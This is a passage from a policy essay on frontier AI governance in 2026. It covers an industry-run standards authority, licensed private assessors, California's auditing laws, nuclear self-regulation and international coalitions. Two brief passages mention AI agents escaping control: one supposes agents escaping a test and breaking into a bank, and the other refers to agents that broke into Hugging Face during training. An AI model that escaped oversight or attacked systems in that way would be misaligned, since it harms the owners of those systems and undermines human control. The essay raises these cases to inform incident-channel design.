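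The more specific details come from unnamed sources. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese-language account by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes its intended tasks:

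- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Certify independent auditors.
- Spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.

The Authority could therefore write the biological weapons test and approve the firms that run it. The companies' working group had not decided who could join the Authority or whether it should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to run all the tests frontier models now need. Stan adds that nobody has set out what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

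By early December the companies did not appear to have launched the Authority. They already have one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they and Microsoft founded in 2023 to develop best practices and share information (CNN, 2023). The Forum can't force its members to do anything. 李 reports that someone who had worked with it warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry.

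### How the federal version stalled

The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Altman, Amodei and Hassabis supported outside testing before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone, because fears about cyberattacks had already led them to improvise regulation twice that summer.

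The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan says the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to objections from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body.

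李 reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If so, the lack of oversight was at least partly the government's choice. It could still last a long time, because a working private body would give Congress one less reason to act.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The companies have modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded mainly by its members' fees. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had imposed up to then, and ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million.

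The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which invites public comments and can reject the rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided, and no law requires it |
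| Money | Mostly members' fees | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's original proposal |
| Approval of rules | SEC | No government oversight |
| Checks | Its own examiners | Outside auditors; its own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then the courts | None reported |

FINRA's power to expel is strong because a brokerage that loses its membership must stop dealing with the public, but a developer expelled from the Standards Authority could still release its models. Expulsion would not hurt a developer unless large customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members.

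Government supervision also helps when a self-regulator is too lenient with its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted some large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, and the dealers profited from it. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers, partly because the dealers had too much influence over it, and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The Standards Authority would have no agency above it to order such changes.

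Congress probably also could not give the Authority FINRA's powers without having an agency supervise it. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought a private body probably could not use so much government power without supervision. Competition law is another reason to involve an agency, because rivals that privately agree to delay their products risk an antitrust suit.

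The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange, filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC on 1 December, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies. Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, so the SEC reviews their rules. But an exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list there, so a developer that disliked these standards could choose another exchange.

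The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that whether a FINRA-style AI regulator worked would depend on its design. So far, the AI companies have copied FINRA's private funding but not its legal powers or supervision.

### Private assessors with a government licence

Governments could also leave testing to private firms but decide which firms may do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government first sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators and requires every developer to hire one. Each regulator works out its own way to achieve the outcome, and they compete to find cheaper or better methods. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the government can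 take away its licence.

This would keep the decision about acceptable risk with elected officials and let the methods change as quickly as the models. It suits catastrophes less well than harms that happen often enough to count, such as car accidents. Suppose a government tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack carried out with a model's help, and a careless assessor lets the chance rise to 1 in 1,000. There would still be a 99% chance of no attack in the next ten years, so the government would probably have no bad outcome to act on. It would have to judge assessors another way, such as by having a safety institute retest some of the models they had passed.

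In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal bill that is close to Hadfield and Clark's design. CAISI would license assessors and could revoke their licences, and large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed assessor twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill that uses the same idea.

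### What California's SB 813 requires

The California bill became weaker as it went through the legislature. The 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to develop safety standards and certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). By July 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, and the final version dropped the commission.

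Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are private assessors with proven expertise in the risks of AI systems. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing assessors for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

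Each assessor must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. It may charge developers market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

However, developers do not have to hire an assessor. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable for harm, and a court can consider an audit as evidence without treating it as conclusive. A developer could therefore skip or fail the biological weapons test and still release its model without breaking this law.

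AB 1405 is stricter, but only on auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up a register of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not assess the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

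California is creating a supply of assessors without requiring anyone to use them. Some demand may come from Illinois, where a law signed in July requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see any material it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. But the audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which leaves the developer to decide how much risk to accept.

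Business groups argued against requiring AI audits in California by telling legislators that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with few standards and too few resources for complex audits. These gaps are also a good reason to start training and certifying auditors before a legislature makes audits compulsory.

### When assessors compete by being lenient

A developer that can choose its assessor has a reason to choose an easy one. A 2013 study by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found that private garages testing vehicle emissions in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient, because banks paid them to rate their mortgage securities. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the official US inquiry into the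 financial crisis.

The number of clients matters. Suppose an assessor has *N* clients that each pay the same fee. If it fails one of them, it loses that client. If it passes a model that it should have failed, it keeps the fee, but with probability *d* the government finds out and takes away its licence, which costs it all *N* fees. The assessor does better by being strict if

*d* × *N* > 1

An assessor with 50 clients will be strict if the chance of discovery is above 2%, but with five clients, roughly the number of frontier developers, the chance must be above 20%. An assessor with a single client has nothing to lose by being lenient, however closely the government watches. Real assessors also care about their reputations and avoiding disasters, but the calculation shows why a market that works for thousands of garages could fail for a handful of laboratories.

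SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would stop developers from openly buying a pass, but an assessor could still worry about losing next year's contract. The best-supported remedy is the one Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, which combined assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work. Anthropic's June framework supports part of this by suggesting government money or a pooled fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

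Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government set hazard levels and place independent examiners inside the companies while they develop models. Examiners who are there every day could catch problems that a yearly audit would miss. But they might grow close to the people they work beside, so the government would need to rotate them.

The Standards Authority could reduce competition among auditors by removing lenient ones from its list. However, the companies that founded the Authority would also be the auditors' main clients. An auditor that blocked an important release would have to trust those companies to let it keep its certificate.

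### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies made self-regulation work fairly well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and check on one another.

The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some team members come from other companies' plants, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches the staff at work for about two weeks and then grades the plant. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but it has announced them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

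Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one in 1990, by the industry's figures. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to run their plants well.

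Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in a 1994 book, called the companies "hostages of each other". Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little to lose by helping one another. Their shared insurer required them to belong to the institute and considered its grades when setting premiums.

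Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. The institute could threaten a company's reputation, but its years of criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown stopped the plant from earning money, and the company's top executives left the following year, after the institute had also pressed for changes.

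Its reviews also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. Government inspectors had also missed the damage.

AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' reasons to police one another, since one disaster could bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so a company that delays a model may lose business to one that doesn't. They would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks. Most importantly, no American regulator has clear legal power to shut down a frontier model if peer pressure fails. Compulsory shared insurance might supply some of the missing pressure, though insurers would struggle to price a risk with so little history.

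### The case for an industry body, and the case against

Lehane argues for voluntary standards mainly because the need is urgent and the companies can begin before Congress acts. The companies also know what happens inside their laboratories, where he wants better monitoring of models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hassabis's point about money is also persuasive. CAISI's budget is tiny compared with what the companies spend, and an industry body could hire people and buy computing power without waiting for Congress to appropriate funds.

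OpenAI presents the Authority as a supplement to law. Lehane says industry standards would "complement—not replace—mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight". This principle is right, but it has no effect until mandatory safeguards exist.

The clearest objection is the conflict of interest, since the companies would help decide which test results should delay their own products. Stan lists Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics of letting the industry police itself. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards. Outside auditors would help with the conflict of interest, but they can only apply the pass mark they are given.

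Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* similarly argues that large laboratories already do most of what the laws OpenAI supports would require, while a smaller firm would have to build a department to comply. Lehane responds that frontier rules should cover only a handful of rich laboratories. This would protect most small firms, provided that somebody neutral decides which laboratories count as frontier.

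Under the reported plan, the Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. The working group does not expect to cover Meta or most open-model developers at first, according to 李, but could include them if their models became capable enough. The founders could therefore set a threshold that burdens a competitor, or one that leaves their own older models untested.

Companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in the association's electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from an antitrust claim over the vote, but by then the plastic conduit maker had lost years of sales.

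The Authority would also have no mandate from voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a clear majority of likely American voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. People outside the United States would have even less influence over a private American body.

On balance, it seems better for the companies to start than to wait, as long as they limit themselves to work that a government could later take over. They could publish test methods, share incident reports and train auditors without deciding how much risk the public should accept. A government could then hold a public consultation on the Authority's standards, change the pass marks and adopt the result.

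The Paris Call already provides a way to do this, because its signatories promised to comply with standards that national authorities recognise. If Britain or Canada formally recognised an amended version of the Authority's standards, OpenAI and Anthropic would be publicly committed to following it, but Google would not, because it did not sign.

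## Which countries take part

Even if Britain and Canada recognised the companies' standards, most frontier developers would still answer to the American or Chinese government, and most of the world's people would have had no say in the decision. The founders of an international system have to choose between starting with a few governments and waiting for nearly all of them. A small group can agree sooner and on stricter rules, but a universal body has wider consent and leaves developers fewer places to avoid regulation.

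### The case for starting small

The argument for a small group has three premises. Every extra government that can refuse makes agreement slower. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so an agreement among them could cover most of the danger. Models change so fast that a standard agreed in 2032 would come too late to help.

Trade talks support the premise that smaller groups of countries agree faster. In 1947, 23 countries needed about seven months to agree on their first joint tariff cuts. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 123 governments more than seven years, although it also covered services and patents.

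The premise about developers is true, but it supports a different group of countries from the one most advocates have in mind. The United States and China are the two most important signatories, and they are not like-minded. A group made up only of democracies would agree more easily, but it would exclude China.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compare a single central organisation for AI with several separate ones. A central body would have more political weight and spare governments the cost of attending many overlapping forums, but it could be slow, and hard to fix if it were badly designed. They also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which an agreement that demands a lot attracts fewer members. They conclude that locking in an inadequate central body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

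The agreements of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well:

| Agreement | Countries | United States and China | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit declaration, February | 86 | Both signed | No concrete commitment to regulate |
| Call for Control, September | 32 by 20 November, plus the European Commission | Neither was among the first signatories | Common standards, and exploring a new institution |
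| Paris Call, November | 18 by 23 November | Neither signed at the launch | Compliance with standards that national authorities recognise |
| US-China incident channel, September | 2 | Both | Alerts about serious incidents |

According to AFP's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, the New Delhi declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and listed voluntary initiatives, but critics found it too generic to protect anyone. The count for the Call for Control comes from Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report.

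By a rough calculation, a small group of countries with strict rules can reduce danger more than a universal agreement with vague ones, provided the group covers enough of the danger. Let *f* be the share of the total danger that comes from developers an agreement covers, and *e* the fraction by which its rules reduce that danger. The agreement then removes *f* × *e* of the total. A small group that covers half the danger and cuts it by 90% removes 45% of the total. A universal agreement would have to cut every developer's risk by 45% to match that, which no vague declaration will do. But a small group that covers only a tenth of the danger would remove 9% with the same strict rules.

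The calculation assumes that outsiders carry on as before. The club does better if its customers push outside developers to follow the rules, and worse if those developers speed up because their rivals have slowed down.

### The case for including everyone

Adding a hundred countries that have no frontier developers barely changes *f* today. One argument for including them anyway is that people in every country could die in an engineered pandemic, and people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it. Another is that a country outside the rules could later offer a developer cheap electricity and no oversight.

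Most countries have had very little say so far. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all. Many UN members have unelected governments, but limiting participation to a few countries does not represent the people living under those governments any better.

Countries can also have a say without having a veto. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, the researcher Bella Wilkinson argued that universal consensus on AI is out of reach in the current political climate, but that coalitions can still align on priority issues.

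Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) compared three groups of countries that could work on standards. The first was the governments that had signed a declaration at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, all of them American partners. The second added China, and the third was open to every country. Fort concluded that all three groups could operate at the same time, with the safety institutes keeping the work consistent.

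Running several tracks is sensible, since a dispute between the United States and China need not stop Kenya and Japan from agreeing on how to test a model in Swahili. But the plan depended on the institutes being able to coordinate the tracks. Since then, the American institute has lost much of its independence, and it did not take part in the network's third joint exercise.

### A club that others could join

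The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 combined a small group of decision-makers with wide membership. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in about six weeks to keep the continent free of military bases and to let one another inspect their stations. Any UN member can join, but only countries that do substantial research in Antarctica get a vote. Almost 60 countries now belong, and about half can vote.

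At the UN in the 1980s, Malaysia attacked the Antarctic Treaty as a self-appointed club of rich states running a continent. Brazil, China and India instead set up research programmes, and by 1985 they had won the right to vote on treaty decisions. Malaysia joined in 2011, without a vote.

An AI agreement could similarly give votes to countries that run a competent testing institute. This would reward countries for building the testing capacity that the system needs, but a small, poor country might never qualify unless it could share an institute with its neighbours. The founders of the Antarctic Treaty had an easier task than the founders of an AI agreement would, because nobody was making money in Antarctica.

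### What the United States wants

In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he again opposed global regulation but said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

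His administration set out its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Chinese companies have indeed proposed such standards at the UN's telecommunications agency. But staying away from standards bodies would help those companies. The administration seems to accept this, because the plan tells American officials to use their positions in those bodies to argue for their own approach.

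The US government therefore objects mainly to new institutions with authority over AI, and much less to technical standards. An American already chairs the ISO and IEC committee on AI. This administration might accept a common method for the biological weapons test if it came from a committee like that one, but would probably reject the same text from a new UN agency.

### What China wants

China prefers to work through the UN, and its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks there on an international institution for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, EconoTimes reports.

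These positions suit China's interests, as the American ones suit America's. Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, where China has many partners. China also promotes open models, which give poorer countries capable AI that no foreign government can switch off.

Releasing models openly is harder to reconcile with a strict safety standard, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The Chinese government would have to decide whether a capability threshold applies to the open models it recommends to others.

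Since August 2023, China has required developers of public chatbots to register them with the authorities, and many must also pass a security assessment. The assessments concentrate on political content, so they are a poor substitute for testing whether a model could help someone build weapons, but Chinese regulators are used to examining models before public release. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments.

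### Europe, Britain and the middle powers

The European Union already has a law that applies to any developer selling there, including American and Chinese ones. Macron supports common rules, but he also told the General Assembly that France intends to compete in frontier AI and that every region should have its own computing power and language models. He wanted countries to be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua.

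Europe has had to weaken a treaty to keep powerful partners. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its 46 members had negotiated it with 11 other countries, including the United States, which signed it under the Biden administration. The convention lets each country choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. That choice removes most of the convention's force for frontier AI, because private companies build it.

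Other countries want different things from a common system. At the same session in September, Brazil's President Lula accused technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried more about who would share in the benefits, and promised a global AI hub for international organisations, development banks, companies and universities.

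Britain stands between the camps. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, but in February 2025 it refused, like the United States, to sign a Paris summit's declaration, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. It has since voted for the UN's scientific panel and signed the Paris Call. It will chair the G20 in 2027.

### The G20 as a middle option

The G20 has 19 member countries plus the European Union and the African Union. In theory it is the best available size, because it includes the United States, China, India and Brazil but is small enough for every leader to sit at one table.

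The United States currently chairs the G20, and the White House wanted members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, an official said before a two-day meeting in North Carolina that began on 1 September (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios hosted the meeting. Unusually for a meeting of governments, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang planned to attend in person and Elon Musk by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety.

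Stan points out that Washington was asking others not to create any body that could write rules, rather than asking them to adopt American rules. That request is easier to obtain because the G20 works by consensus, so one member can block a proposal. The G20 can't compel anyone, but governments often cite its language when they write policy at home. In 2019 its members endorsed non-binding principles on AI, largely taken from the OECD's.

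The G20 has created an international body before. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system and has no treaty powers. In the same week as the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. Governments created the board only after banks had failed, which is a poor model for AI because the first disaster could be a pandemic.

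The G20 leaders' summit is due on 14 and 15 December at a Miami golf resort owned by President Trump's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that it will be the first G20 summit in the United States since 2009 and that local experts expected AI to be a major topic. The host has considerable control over who takes part, so even full members are not guaranteed a seat. For example, Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a full member.

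Britain takes over the chair after Miami, and South Korea follows in 2028. Both have hosted AI safety summits and have testing institutes. A chair can put common tests or a shared incident scale on the agenda and commission the technical work, but the United States will still be able to refuse to agree to a text. Britain could avoid that problem by asking only for methods that any member may use, without raising the question of a new body.

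### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made some progress with each other, apart from the larger schemes that one or the other has rejected or supported. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This revived an idea from the Biden years, when officials from both sides met once, in Geneva in May 2024.

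After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each side published its own version of the terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to discuss risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version uses "AI" in both places. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing expected it "in November 2026". Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs.

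Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider plan on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

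A week later there was still no public account of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officers need to know which events to report. A 1971 agreement made this clear by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

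The channel could still be valuable when an accident might be mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese bank's computers. Chinese officials might think the US government is responsible and retaliate. An early warning would help both countries, even if they agreed on nothing else. Both governments have less reason to report an accident that stays inside their own laboratories and reveals how capable their models are.

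When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but the Chinese account lists no specific mechanism for AI.

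Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Xinhua's account does not include this agreement. Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a wider promise is plausible. Until both governments publish the same wording, other countries should treat Bessent's statement as one side's description of a conversation.

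The United States and China continued to compete that same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva in July. The General Assembly designed it as a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare approaches. The next session will be in New York in 2027. The meeting ends with a summary by its two chairs and cannot adopt a binding standard.

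That design made the Dialogue easy to accept and brought in the 111 newcomers that Guterres often mentions. It also lets a country attend and agree with everything without changing anything at home. The chairs' summaries could be more useful if they recorded which governments did and did not support a common test, because a smaller group could then see who was ready to join.

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. According to allAfrica, he admits that its institutions, designed after the Second World War, are "not adequately equipped" for power that is moving from states to a few companies and individuals. Both claims seem right. The UN has the best claim to set the rules, but it is among the organisations least able to write them quickly.

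### What smaller states asked for in Bridgetown

The Bridgetown summit in November gave countries without frontier developers more attention than the earlier meetings had. 尚 and 谭 report that the UN expected about 150 participants and more than 250 came. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the UN also expected Chinese experts. The organisers excluded military AI and planned no negotiated text.

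Global Issues reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the proposed risk framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres told the summit that no single model would suit every country. He wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents. This programme is modest enough that an administration that rejects global governance could in principle take part.

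Prime Minister Mottley argued that safety and inclusion belong together, because a country that can't understand or regulate an AI system can't protect its people from it. A World Bank report cited by Gill supports her argument, counting 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. If an agent attacked hospitals in a country without such a team, an international alert might not reach anyone who could act on it.

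The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that every country have access to a basic level of computing power through the regional pools of chips.

That level can be quite low for testing. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so two servers could hold a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights and have enough memory left to run it. A regional centre could therefore run most open models, and it could test closed ones over the internet if developers gave it access. Good testers would be much harder to find than chips. Mottley also wants countries to be able to build AI, which would take far more computing power than any pool now under discussion is likely to provide.

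Mottley also complained that small states often have no chance to share their views on "the rules that affect them". Giving each country one vote on AI standards would let states with a small share of the world's people outvote the rest, and the largest powers would probably refuse to join. The board of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, is a better model. It has 24 members, half from developing countries, and reserves one seat for small island states and another for the least developed countries. A standards council with similar seats would give Barbados and its neighbours a say without seating all 193 governments.

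### Can standards work without the United States or China?

The best argument that standards can work without every country is that developers want to sell abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call although their government did not, and a coalition including Europe, Japan, Canada and India could make the biological weapons test a condition of sale. Governments that stay out at first may also join later. China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community did, but both had joined by 1992, after the parties set up a fund for developing countries.

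The best argument that other countries can't set effective AI safety standards without the United States and China is that the danger starts where developers train and test their models. Only the US government can send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco against the owner's wishes, and only the Chinese government can do so in Hangzhou. The United States can also punish a coalition that restricts its companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and coalition members would depend on those chips. The Montreal Protocol had US support from the start, which such a coalition would lack.

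Treaties without the great powers have a mixed record. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which would have limited its greenhouse gas emissions, and the protocol set no limit for China. The countries that remained bound by limits largely met them, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The treaty banning landmines, also from 1997, did better for a time. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out, yet the legal trade in mines almost ended and American forces nearly stopped using them. Russia then laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty.

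Which countries an AI standard needs depends on what it covers. A coalition could enforce a test on models that companies sell from their own servers. It would have much less control over models still in training, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it would have to rely on the developer's promises. It could do very little about a dangerous model that anyone can download. A standard for downloadable models needs China as well as the United States, since a strict American rule would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights.

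A coalition could begin with models on sale and let the United States and China join parts of the agreement. The United States might accept a common test method but reject the body that enforces it, and China might accept incident reports before it accepts inspections. Partial membership would annoy members that had accepted every duty. It would still be better than delaying the weapons test until the two countries agree on everything else, as long as the coalition does not tell its citizens that they are safe from models it cannot regulate.
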